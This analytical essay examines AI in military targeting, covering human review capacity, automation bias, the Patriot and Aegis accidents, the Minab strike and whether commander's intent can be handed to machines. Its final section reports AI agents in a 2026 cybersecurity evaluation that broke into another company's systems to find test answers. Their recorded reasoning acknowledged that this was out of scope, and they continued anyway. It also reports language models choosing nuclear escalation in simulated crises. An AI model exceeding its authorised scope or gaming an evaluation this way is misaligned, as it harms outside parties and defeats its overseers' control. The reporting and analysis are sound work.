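The claim that about 20 people now do targeting work that took about 2,000 in 2003 predates the Iran war. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. The study reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion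 of Iraq. The 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

The corps did this in exercises, which ranged from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco gives no figures for speed or accuracy, and the phrase "benefitted from" suggests that the 2,000 may include people who supported the cell from elsewhere. The comparison is reasonable evidence that software saves a great deal of staff work, but it doesn't show how many people approved targets in Iran.

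The same study reports that army leaders hoped to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour to choose or dismiss targets. Even with the best software the army had, 20 people sharing those decisions equally would each have 72 seconds per decision, less than the lone approver in the illustration.

### Why Ukraine wants autonomy

Ukraine is automating partly because it is short of soldiers, and quick decisions matter less to it than the debate about speed suggests. A Cipher Brief opinion piece that favours some autonomy describes a Russian drone unit, Rubicon, that has hunted Ukrainian operators since 2024. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. Front-line units are at 50 to 60% of full strength, and some are at only 30%. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that 200,000 troops are absent without leave and two million men are evading mobilisation.

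Fedorov wants to take drone operators off the battlefield. His ultimate goal is full autonomy, but his nearer goal is to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, which would protect them without delegating any decision. In late 2025, remotely controlled ground robots reportedly held front-line positions for 45 days while their operators stayed somewhere safe. But remote control needs a working link, which jamming can break, and a shortage of people encourages an army to give each operator more machines. Operator losses can therefore lead indirectly to autonomy, even when a person has enough time to decide.

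Speed matters more in analyzing targets. Ukraine's Avengers software can detect up to 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week in drone and camera video, and people still validate the targets and allocate weapons. If each detection took five minutes to check, the work would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 analysts working 40 hours each. That is a modest number for a national army, but an exhausted one may not have 25 to spare, and some detections would take far longer to check.

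Most Ukrainian strikes probably still have a person guiding or supervising them, but no reliable count exists. The Cipher Brief says that full autonomy "remains rare" and that most systems keep an operator in or on the loop. The machine mainly handles the last stretch of flight, navigation through jamming and collision avoidance. Officials say drones accounted for more than 80% of the enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025, but that figure includes drones that people flew by hand. Petraeus and Flanagan estimate that thousands of drones out of millions have AI-assisted targeting, which would put the share below 1%. Their estimate counts drones rather than strikes, and even AI-assisted targeting often leaves the choice of target to a person.

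### The human bottleneck

Yossi Sariel can be right that there is a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and the British officer can also be right that there is nearly always time for a yes or no. Sariel was concerned with how many targets a force can process in a day, and the officer with how much time each one allows. Suppose each target stays available for ten minutes and a review takes five. There is time to review any one target, but if 20 appear every hour, one officer can review only 12, and the force loses the other eight. A second officer raises the capacity to 24, enough for all 20 if they arrive at a steady rate.

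Adding officers would therefore remove much of Sariel's bottleneck without delegating anything to machines, as long as enough officers are available and each target can still be struck after its review. Delegation becomes harder to avoid when even a single review takes longer than the time available, as with the missile.

AI can tighten the bottleneck by speeding up the search for targets while leaving approval as it was. It could also ease it. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in 2026 that before this software people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS. Taken literally, that is less than two minutes of analysis per hour. If software cut the gathering from 58 minutes to eight, a staff could spend the 50 minutes saved thinking about the same target, or it could process six targets in the hour and give each the same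 two minutes. Sariel's phrase is based on the assumption that commanders will want more targets.

### When an opponent's speed forces one's own

The usual argument against spending that time on review is that the enemy won't. The Economist writes that if one army uses AI to find and hit targets faster, the other may have to use AI to keep up, as has long been true in air defence. Klare reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said AI tools helped his leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react".

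The argument works when the enemy's action shortens one's own deadline. A faster missile gives the defender less time to respond. An artillery duel can work the same way, up to a point. If a gun crew fires and drives off after four minutes, the enemy can hit them only by shooting back before then. Cutting the enemy's response time from three minutes to one adds little until the crew learns to leave after two. Both sides then have a reason to speed up again.

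But the crew responded to faster fire by moving sooner, and did not have to approve its own targets any faster. A force facing a faster opponent has to respond somehow, but it may do so by hiding, dispersing, jamming or using decoys. When Ukraine's operators were being hunted, it first moved them further from danger. An enemy's use of machines to choose targets therefore doesn't by itself require a force to remove people from the same decision. That would take evidence that the force is losing because of the time it spends on approval.

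That could happen in a war between forces that can each find and sink the other's ships within minutes. The Iran war doesn't show whether it would, because US forces had local air superiority by the time Caine spoke, about 57 hours after the first strikes.

### Where speed brings no gain

Saving time on approval helps little if another step takes far longer. B-2 bombers flew a 37-hour round trip from the United States to hit underground sites in Iran. Cutting a ten-minute approval to ten seconds would reduce the combined time for approval and the outbound flight by less than 1%, and the sites could not move in the meantime. The saving would matter only if the crew received a new target on the way.

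Faster targeting can also produce more strikes without helping to achieve the war's objective. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) uses the military historian Martin van Creveld's distinction between efficiency, which saves time and labour, and efficacy, which achieves the objective. Its examples go back to the Vietnam War, when the US Air Force used computers to process signals from sensors in the jungles of Laos and direct attacks on North Vietnamese supplies. The project was expensive, at best mildly successful, and easy for the enemy to fool. In Afghanistan, targeting on an industrial scale did not stop the Taliban from retaking the country. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whose targeting cell is now the standard of efficiency for Maven, precision strikes meant to kill senior leaders failed and killed more than 100 bystanders.

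These cases don't show that slower targeting would have worked better. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde are criticising a way of thinking about war, and other causes contributed to each failure. But the number of targets struck is a poor measure of progress for commanders, and a system that raises that number can look successful while the war goes badly.

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has claimed that a system which cuts the time from detection to strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete, Al-Monitor reports. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reported in late November that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that braved the Strait of Hormuz, months after the campaign's 13,000 strikes. Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". US officials could argue that rapid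 strikes kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost, and that a slower campaign might have left it stronger. Even so, Iran had not become obsolete as Karp's claim would predict, because it was still fighting after nearly nine months.

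## Whether people can supervise machines at speed

More time to review a machine's recommendations helps only if the reviewer finds the wrong ones. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors lets 20 through, while one who catches 10% lets 45 through. The headquarters can truthfully say in both cases that a person approved every strike, so that statement doesn't show how well the reviewer catches errors.

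The better reviewer may look worse. Suppose this reviewer also rejects 4% of the 950 correct recommendations. The reviewer then loses 38 good targets while stopping 30 errors, so more than half of the rejections are mistakes. A commander who wants more targets will notice the 38 lost ones, whereas a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time and causes no delay.

Better software can reduce the harm even if reviewers become careless. If only 1% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches just 10% of the errors, nine errors get through, fewer than the careful reviewer let through before. But if the force uses the better software to process 5,000 recommendations, the number is back to 45.

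### How supervision fails

Automation bias lowers the share of errors that people catch. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of it. One is an error of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output, such as when an officer shells a tractor because the software labelled it a tank. The other is an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alert, such as when an officer doesn't recheck an old target.

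Time pressure makes this worse, but it also happens without time pressure. One of their examples is the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The people who believed the software over the sub-postmasters had more than a few seconds to decide.

Repetition also makes human checks less careful. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece in Military Times, describes a medical machine that kept halting with unclear error messages. Operators cleared these by pressing a key, dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the machine really malfunctioned, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses. A targeting officer whose software is right 95 times in 100 similarly gets used to approving its output.

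Watching a machine that rarely fails is also hard work. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working with Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. In 2004 a general asked his laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody can expect this of them, because people can't stay alert for long while nothing happens. When something does happen, people who have only been monitoring are slower to notice and take control, and they also lose the skills they would need.

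As one person supervises more systems, the wait for a decision grows faster than the number of systems. Suppose each drone in a group asks its operator for a decision every four minutes on average, at random times, and a proper check takes 20 seconds. With five drones, the operator is busy 42% of the time, and a request waits about seven seconds on average before the operator turns to it. With ten drones, the operator is busy 83% of the time and the average wait is 50 seconds. Doubling the number of drones makes the wait seven times as long because requests more often arrive while the operator is still handling earlier ones.

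Finally, a reviewer needs some evidence that differs from the machine's to catch an error. Suppose a second reviewer, who also catches 60% of errors, checks what the first one approved. If the two work from separate evidence and tend to miss different things, the 20 remaining errors fall to eight. If both read the same faulty file, they may miss the same errors and both approve all 20.

### Patriot in 2003

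During the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in two shootdowns of friendly aircraft, partly because its operators lacked separate evidence. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, engineers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more cluttered airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

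When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for an operator to control each engagement. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none, and the Army grew complacent. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that this would end badly. The Army then shortened training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews. By 2002, as Kahn and colleagues note, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

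At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry into the accident that followed.

A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The computer had classified the Tornado by its flight profile. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The crew sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the men on board didn't know about. The battery also hadn't loaded a second set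 of codes that all coalition aircraft used.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed, and Patriot would probably have reclassified it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry considered that they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado with that wider picture.

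The American investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures when they fired (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including doctrine and training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

A person made this decision, but the only evidence beyond the machine's classification was that a transponder sent no signal. The case also shows the risk of preset limits, because the classification criteria were such limits and the people who wrote them had not adapted them to the war the crew would be fighting.

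After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley explains that they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready. Ten days later, this precaution contributed to the second shootdown. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile but did find a US Navy F/A-18, and the shootdown killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

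US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that version, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. Each report made the operators more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

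The two accounts differ on whether the first radar track came from an aircraft and on whether anyone meant to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents. If Central Command's version is right, three posts agreed, but their agreement was much weaker evidence than three independent sightings, because they heard one another's reports and two used the same type of radar.

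The board's figures also show why a warning from Patriot deserved some doubt. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine, and none did any damage. It also mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one for every 20,000 sorties but two of only 11 engagements on Hawley's count. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a system that rarely mistakes a friend for an enemy can be wrong in a large share of its engagements.

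The board concluded that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war, and it called for more oversight and control by operators. Hawley is less hopeful about that remedy because he thinks people are very poor at supervising such systems. He writes that a badly trained crew turns an automated system into a "de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode.

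### Aegis and the opposite mistake

The Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as the Army's Patriot, including firing without human input, but Kahn and colleagues found that the two services governed them very differently.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference in doctrine | Automatic engagement by default | Decisions by the crew |
| Setting the automation | Mostly all or nothing in automatic mode, according to Hawley | Crews can switch on separate rules for identifying, filtering and firing |
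| Identifying a contact | Crews relied heavily on the system's classification | Several trained sailors take part, even when the system is in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that identification equipment may fail |

An Aegis crew can let the system challenge every aircraft in an area automatically but keep identification and firing for themselves. A commander can therefore choose how much to delegate at each step, instead of being either in or on the loop for the whole engagement.

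Human supervision of the Aegis combat system did not prevent the cruiser USS Vincennes from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Their error differed from that of the Patriot crews, who believed a wrong classification. The Vincennes crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time, had intelligence warnings of an attack, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, the year before.

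A more recent naval investigation also found fault with the crew. In December 2024, while its group was under attack in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F returning to its carrier and nearly hit another. Both people aboard the downed jet survived. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the Navy blamed too little training with the rest of the group, poor cohesion within the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", its term for crew members speaking up to stop a mistake. The published summary does not describe what part automation played.

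A few accidents can't show which service's method is safer, especially since the two systems do different jobs. They do show that telling people to trust the machine less isn't enough to fix supervision, because a crew under stress can misread good information as easily as it can accept bad information.

### Who takes a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how often people follow a machine and which people are most likely to, two things that accidents don't show. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

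Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more rounds, with either ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished training and testing.

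People changed their answer 23% of the time overall. Among those who received advice from AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. The peak was higher, at 29%, when only familiarity was measured, meaning whether people had heard or read about AI. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them aware of its limits.

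Participants switched three or four percentage points more often in harder rounds, and those who had done well in practice switched less. They followed the human analyst most often when the adviser was fully trained, but were more likely to follow the AI when the adviser was still in training.

The curve is useful evidence about reliance but weaker evidence about automation bias. The main measure counts any change of answer, including a change from wrong to right, so the drop to 16% could mean that experts rejected some good advice too. The sample also included few real experts, since only 25 people answered both knowledge questions perfectly.

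The participants were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little because the task was so simple, and they may be right about recognising aircraft. But a Patriot operator must protect comrades, follow doctrine, and answer to an officer if a missile gets through.

In an article on nuclear stability, Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. Patriot's history is a reason for caution, because the Army had plenty of experience with the system after 1991, but nearly all of it was of success, which made the Army trust the system more. Experience probably helps most when it includes the machine's failures.

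### What sources allege about Lavender

The most serious allegation that people reviewed targets in name only concerns Lavender, an Israeli tool that +972 Magazine described in April 2024. One of the magazine's unnamed sources reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military, which calls Lavender a database, denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine targets independently.

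If the source's account is accurate, the review was too narrow as well as too short. Checking that a target is male can catch a woman the software marked by mistake, but not a man. Spending five minutes on that check instead of 20 seconds would catch no more of the wrongly marked men.

The system's error rate is also in doubt. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 10 to 20%, but the figure is second-hand and unverified. It could be the share of non-militants the software wrongly marks, or the share of marked people who are not militants. In a city of 100,000 adults, 2,000 of them militants, wrongly marking 10% of the non-militants would affect 9,800 people. If instead 10% of a list of 2,000 names were wrong, it would affect 200. Nobody can judge how useful a reviewer's 20-second check was without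 knowing which rate the figure describes.

### What is known about Minab

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Minab school strike, so most of the detail comes from officials who described it anonymously to Bloomberg. Other outlets relayed Bloomberg's report.

In those accounts, the error began years before the war. American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, although satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The force had the independent evidence it needed, but the people preparing the strike never received it.

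Two further checks might have caught the mistake. One was the hours staff once spent preparing lists of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran they used Maven Smart System to do much of that work in minutes. The other was a review by the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose job includes mapping where civilians are. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that no one from those teams reviewed the site.

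The part AI played remains unresolved. No public evidence shows that software decided to attack the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, but this claim is second-hand and only the inquiry could settle it. David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. Former military officials were more definite. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that they told Semafor "Humans — not AI — are to blame" and pointed to the old data that people had put into Maven.

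If some personnel did expect Maven to flag outdated intelligence, as the officials say, they made an error of omission. Palantir, which disclaims responsibility for the data, says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because the staff may have assumed the software was checking the data while the company assumed the staff was.

More accurate image recognition would not necessarily have helped at Minab. Military Times puts Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%, but there was a building at the Minab coordinates, and the mistake was about who was using it.

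A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, and put the number of dead at more than 150, Hindustan Times reports. The finding concerns whether the strike was lawful and does not establish what Maven did.

### Which remedies have worked

Armed forces and companies have tried several ways to improve supervision, mostly after accidents rather than in controlled trials. One was to keep launchers on standby so that commanders could check again before firing, but an officer could release the hold without realising that this would fire a missile. Such a hold protects people only if it is clear to the officer that releasing it means deciding to shoot.

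The Army also changed its training after 2003. It taught crews that the system can be wrong, showed them how to question its classifications, and rehearsed incidents like the two shootdowns. In 2017 Hawley reported that the same kinds of mistakes still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. The Army had not made the training much longer, so this is evidence only against a modest change in the syllabus, not against training in general.

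Adding warnings has had mixed results outside the armed forces. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to give inattentive drivers more prominent alerts, and four months later regulators opened a new investigation that covered the update. In 2009 the crew of Air France Flight 447 received so many alerts at once that they could hardly tell what was happening, and their aircraft crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues link the Tesla accidents mainly to drivers who misunderstand what the system can do, but they cite the Air France crash as evidence that poor design can lead even highly trained people to fail.

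Software can also check other software. After Minab, Palantir added a tool to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Zee News reports that, according to a person familiar with the tool, it had already found some anomalies. No one has released the number it misses, which is more important. The tool could make matters worse if officers who already expected Maven to catch old data become more confident that it does.

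The accidents most strongly support the use of independent evidence. The British inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the Patriot crew, and at Minab the school's own website would have contradicted the database. These are judgements about what would have happened, not results of trials, but both suggest that at least one person should look for evidence that the target is wrong, in sources that the recommending software did not use. This is feasible for a fixed target days before a strike, but rarely for a missile that arrives in a minute. In that case, the separate evidence has to come from other sensors and reach the crew before the alarm does.

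The order in which people see evidence may also matter. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas the Patriot crew first saw the Tornado as a symbol marking it as a missile. A force could test this by having some reviewers commit to a judgement before seeing the recommendation and others see the recommendation first, then comparing how many errors each group catches.

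To make that comparison, the force needs recommendations it knows are wrong, and it can plant them itself. If supervisors hide 20 false targets among the real ones and a reviewer catches 12, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few targets the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80%. A hundred planted errors would narrow the range to roughly 50 to 70% at the same catch rate. The false targets have to resemble real mistakes, such as a closed base that is now a school, because absurd ones are too easy to spot. The force also needs a separate safeguard to keep planted targets from reaching a weapon.

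A limit on how many systems one person supervises should rest on the same kind of measurement. The average waits in the earlier illustration assume that requests arrive at random. In an attack, they would arrive at once, and the fifth drone in the queue would wait 80 seconds while the operator dealt with the other four. The limit therefore has to be set for the busiest minutes of a mission.

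## Whether a commander's intent can be given to a machine

Limiting how many machines one person supervises does little good if the machines don't act as that person intended. This can happen in three ways. The order may not cover a case that arises. The machine may misread the situation and apply a good rule to the wrong facts. Or it may pursue the stated goal by means the commander would forbid.

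Each failure needs a different remedy. A commander can fix an omission by adding a line to the order, but extra lines won't help a drone that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The use of forbidden means is the hardest failure to prevent with written orders, because the commander has to foresee methods as well as events, and a capable machine may find methods nobody listed.

### Payne's argument

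Kenneth Payne of King's College London argued in his 2015 essay *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* that commanders can't write down all of their intent beforehand. Modern communications let generals direct small actions themselves, but Payne expected autonomous machines to cause the opposite problem, leaving commanders with too little control over how a subordinate interprets their orders.

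An order has to specify what the machine should achieve, how hard it should fight, and what losses and violence are acceptable, all of which the word "victory" leaves open. Payne calls this a problem of revealed preferences, meaning that people often discover what they want only when they have to choose. A government may intend to hold an island whatever the losses, then find after losing its first ship that it isn't willing to. It can radio its new goal to an admiral, but a machine that acts in seconds, or has lost contact, will still be working towards the old one.

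If Payne is right, a longer order won't solve the problem. Lacey's order of tens of thousands of pages would record what the staff expected to want, and events can change what they want.

The argument is weaker for prohibitions than for trade-offs. A commander who at midnight forbids strikes on a working hospital will almost certainly still forbid them at dawn, but may by then have changed their mind about how many soldiers' lives a bridge is worth. Human subordinates also work from orders written before the event, and they cope because they have enough in common with the commander to guess how the commander would weigh a new case. How well a machine can work from such orders depends on how accurately it can make the same guesses.

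Payne accepted that a person could step in before the machine decides, though this would slow the response. The delay is sometimes worth it, since it is better to lose a robot than to kill the wrong people. But he thought pausing for guidance was a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines respond quickly. He opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and expected them to stretch mission command to its limit.

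### Surprises in the corridor

The corridor order shows the limits of written intent. It lets armed drones strike moving enemy armour in a valley between 04:00 and 07:00, while a brigade withdraws across a river.

Suppose several families have been sheltering since midnight in a barn beside the valley road. The order tells the drones to return if civilian traffic enters the corridor, but these people were there before it took effect and aren't moving, and the barn is not a hospital or a school. When a tank passes 30 metres from the barn, a drone following the order exactly strikes the tank. Either the drone misread the situation because its sensors missed the families, or its sensors detected them and the order didn't cover the case. The instruction to hold fire in unexpected conditions helps only if someone has programmed the software to treat people in a barn as unexpected.

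The commander could add a rule against striking within 100 metres of anyone on foot. But infantry often walk beside their tanks, so the rule could protect the column the drones are there to stop. To avoid that, the software would have to tell soldiers from civilians in the dark.

The commander's view may also change during the night. The commander might accept some risk to the people in the barn at 04:10, when 2,000 soldiers are still waiting to cross, but find the same risk indefensible at 06:50, when 20 are left. Payne argues that the commander may not know how much risk to accept until they have to choose.

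Captured vehicles cause a different failure. Suppose soldiers from the brigade have taken two enemy tanks and are driving them back to the river. The order permits strikes only on enemy armour, which excludes these two. But the software recognises only the model of a tank and can't tell who is inside, so the drones attack. No rewording of the commander's intent would prevent this. A transponder might, although the Tornado crew died partly because theirs had failed and they didn't know. The simplest remedy is to restrict the soldiers rather than the drones, by keeping captured tanks out of the corridor until 07:00.

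Suppose jamming cuts the link at 04:40, and at 05:00 the two governments announce a ceasefire that begins at 05:30. The lost-link rule allows the drones to keep striking until 07:00, 90 minutes into the ceasefire. The drones cannot tell from what they observe in the valley that the fighting should have stopped, because enemy tanks may still be moving, perhaps back to their barracks. A more intelligent machine would have the same problem, as would a human crew out of radio contact.

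Authority that expires helps here. If the drones had to stop 20 minutes after their last contact, they would stop at 05:00. But an enemy could then stop the whole formation by jamming the valley for 20 minutes.

The order also allows methods the commander would reject. Suppose the valley road crosses a narrow bridge in a village. The drones could wait until the leading tank is on the bridge and destroy the tank there, so that the wreck blocks the rest of the column. This follows the order and serves its purpose well. But if the bridge is the villagers' only way out, the commander might have refused to allow it.

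### Simulated nuclear crises

Language models may seem better suited to such gaps than a list of rules because they have learned from a large amount of human writing, including writing on strategy, and can take orders in ordinary language. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how three models behave when they are told the stakes of a crisis but not where to stop.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely inspired by the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, described only in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out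 nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

The study's best-known figure is that 95% of games, 20 out of 21, involved at least some use of tactical nuclear weapons, such as a limited strike on a military target. The paper gives the same percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear signals without necessarily using a weapon. Neither figure counts all-out nuclear war, which players reached three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. Payne's totals for all-out war include those two accidents, so the 95% figure for tactical use may also include accidental strikes.

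Retellings blur the difference between what the models did and how they reasoned. The Innovator's *The Rise Of Killer Machines* reports that in 95% of the crises the models treated nuclear escalation as a strategic move rather than a last resort. The percentage counts what happened in the games, but the description of how the models treated escalation is an interpretation of their reasoning.

Payne found that the models, which had not been given a threshold, treated all-out war as the critical one. Human strategists have traditionally placed it much lower, at any use of nuclear weapons. A commander who didn't state the lower threshold, because every officer already knows it, could be badly surprised. The models also never chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, even when they were losing.

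GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, the highest level it reached was typically about that of moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With one, it was typically between threatening the enemy's cities and preparing to strike them. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Most military orders contain a time limit, so a model that seems restrained in untimed tests may not stay restrained in an operation. However, the deadline games also used different scenarios, including one about an imminent nuclear attack, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

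The game's rules and instructions both favoured escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with enough territory won. In one scenario, players were warned that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation, and in another they were told that all options must be considered. Payne assumed that the players' real aim would be the security of their state, but notes that the code did not make this explicit. So the models may have been pursuing the goal they were given rather than the more important one, which was not written down. An order can also fail because it leaves out the most important goal.

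Payne also cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the three he tested, which has since happened. He had no human players for comparison, though he cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models in Payne's games played heads of state, with no superior to obey, so the games show how they fill gaps but don't test whether they follow a commander's intent.

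### Plans in a video game

COA-GPT, a program from the US Army's research laboratory, takes instructions from a person and uses a language model to write courses of action, the alternative plans a staff prepares for a commander. Goecks and Waytowich (*COA-GPT*, 2024) tested it on a battle in the video game StarCraft II, where 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy all enemy forces and seize an objective on the far side.

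The program received the mission, the terrain, the position of every unit and extracts from doctrine. It then gave each unit one command, which the unit followed for the rest of the battle. Goecks and Waytowich measured friendly losses, enemy losses and a total score. A plan earned ten points for each friendly unit that advanced across a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost ten points for each friendly unit destroyed or pulled back across a bridge.

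COA-GPT wrote its plans in seconds. Working from text alone and without human feedback, it scored higher on average than the earlier AI methods, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles to train. Two rounds of human feedback raised its scores further, and the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods did, and the expert lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because the expert and the other methods could adjust their commands throughout the battle. That fits Payne's argument, because COA-GPT's units had to carry out decisions made before the fighting started.

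The score also includes a judgement that the commander should make. It gives one lost friendly unit the same weight as one destroyed enemy unit, so a one-for-one trade leaves the score unchanged. A commander who needs those tanks again tomorrow would give friendly losses more weight, but the mission text put no limit on losses. The score therefore determines how hard to fight, which is the question Payne raises, and nobody asked the commander.

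Goecks and Waytowich describe the plans as aligned with the commander's intent, but the evidence for this is thin. The feedback consisted of the same two specific corrections for every plan. One was to make both aviation units attack the enemy's aviation. In the example they show, the program followed both corrections. This is good evidence that it can follow instructions, but understanding intent would mean acting well on something the commander hadn't mentioned.

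The sample is also smaller than it looks, because each version's 50 runs came from only five plans, each simulated ten times in a game with little randomness. The enemy held fixed positions, apart from one unit that flew a set patrol. The language model was a version of GPT-4, far behind current models, so the results on plan quality are out of date. The score would still leave out the same things if a better model wrote the plans.

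### Agents that exceeded their scope

In July 2026, AI agents pursued a stated goal by means their developer had not authorised. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' cybersecurity skills when agents acted outside their assigned tasks and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had earlier said the models were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" and without malicious intent.

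The agents' recorded reasoning includes remarks that what they were doing might be out of scope or unauthorised, but the work continued. They therefore did not simply lack information about their limits. For a commander, this is worse than an omission in the order, because adding the missing line might have changed nothing.

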